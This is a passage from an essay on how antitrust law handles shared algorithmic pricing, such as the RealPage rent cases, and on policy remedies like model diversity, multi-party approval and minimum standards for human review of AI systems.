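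Legislators could also decide in advance who has to answer. Lukes points out that the position people hold can make them legally responsible for something they did not cause. A law could make the supplier of a screening model responsible for errors that repeat across all its customers, whether or not the supplier was at fault.

### When the law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, covers agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol stations break it if they agree to charge the same price, but not if each just watches the other's sign and matches it, even if drivers pay just as much. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone isn't enough. One practical reason for requiring an agreement is that a court banning matching would have to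 order each station to set its prices as if it couldn't see the other's sign.

Lawsuits over rents have tested how well this law deals with shared software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes software that used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers, and had "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

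The government alleged more than the landlords' use of the same product. It alleged that they had agreed with RealPage to share data and to use software that both sides knew would align prices, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings of RealPage's customers.

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use other landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check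 RealPage's compliance for three years.

People disagree about how much the settlement achieves. The government told the court that it fully resolved the problem, but a group that favours tougher enforcement had criticised it (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, concluded that landlords could mostly carry on as before. The settlement limits what landlords can learn about one another, but they can all still use RealPage. If its models tend towards high rents for some other reason, the settlement will leave that shared cause of high rents in place.

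Renters had also sued, and in October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, reports that 41 property companies will pay but deny doing anything illegal. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the case against it continues. Because these defendants settled, the court did not have to decide whether they had conspired.

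In a similar case in 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against people who had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had each licensed the same pricing software, but they had not pooled confidential data through it. The law currently seems much better suited to cases where competitors share confidential information than to cases where they only use the same model.

Some states have tried to close part of this gap. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from competing owners. The ban took effect that December, after RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds. A California law on shared pricing algorithms in all industries took effect in January 2026. It still requires an agreement or coercion, but it makes an agreement easier to allege in court. New York's law comes closer to dealing with a common cause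 because it targets the shared tool, but it may also stop landlords from using such software in harmless ways.

### Remedies and their costs

If the problem has a common cause, such as a shared model, the obvious remedy is variety. Suppose two lenders both use the best available model, which wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers. Those 5% can't get a loan from either lender. If one lender switches to a model that wrongly refuses 8%, the average error rises to 6.5%, but if the models' errors are independent, only 0.4% of good borrowers are refused by both. The lender that switches loses some good customers so that borrowers have a second chance, and it may want compensation. Regulators would also have more models to inspect, and the benefit shrinks if the models make the same mistakes.

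Variety does little to reduce cumulative advantage. The usual remedy is redistribution, but a single transfer isn't enough because the same process starts again afterward. High taxes may also drive investment abroad, which is the investors' veto that Fred Block described. Requiring rival networks to connect weakens the feedback that produces the advantage, but common standards are slow to change, and a security flaw in one can affect every network that uses it.

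A state can guard against capture, where someone gains control of the institution meant to restrain them, by requiring approvals from several independent bodies. Suppose three officials must approve each request to use a powerful AI system, and each misses 10% of the harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets through. If all three rely on the same AI adviser and miss the same requests, one in ten gets through. Requiring approvals also blocks useful work. If each official wrongly rejects 5% of the good requests, again independently, about 14% of good requests are rejected, and the rest take longer. An official with a veto can also demand favours in return for not using it.

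Tacit coordination on prices needs a different remedy. In the pricing experiments, prices fell when agents couldn't see what their rivals charged. But customers need to see prices to find the cheapest seller, so a regulator would have to hide each seller's prices from its rivals but not from buyers, which is nearly impossible for a petrol station.

Remedies that spread AI among more companies may also increase the competition that leads to gradual disempowerment. Suppose an AI company with no close rivals spends 5% of its revenue on people who review its systems' decisions. A regulator splits it into five companies offering similar services. The first to dismiss its reviewers can cut its prices by 5%, and the other four may have to follow to keep their customers. The market is then less concentrated, but people have less influence over what the systems do.

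This objection is sound, but it doesn't make monopoly safe. A monopolist could also dismiss the reviewers and keep the savings, and its customers would have nowhere else to go. It would be better to combine competition with minimum standards for every firm. Young describes the argument that labour law, by setting a floor for wages and conditions, lets employers who want to treat their workers decently do so without fear that less scrupulous rivals will undercut them. A law could require human reviewers in the same way.

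Such a law needs an enforcer strong enough to control all five companies, and somebody has to keep that enforcer in check. The law also wouldn't bind companies in other countries. The five companies could instead promise one another to keep their reviewers, but this agreement between competitors would raise their costs and probably their prices, so they would want legal advice about the Sherman Act before signing it.
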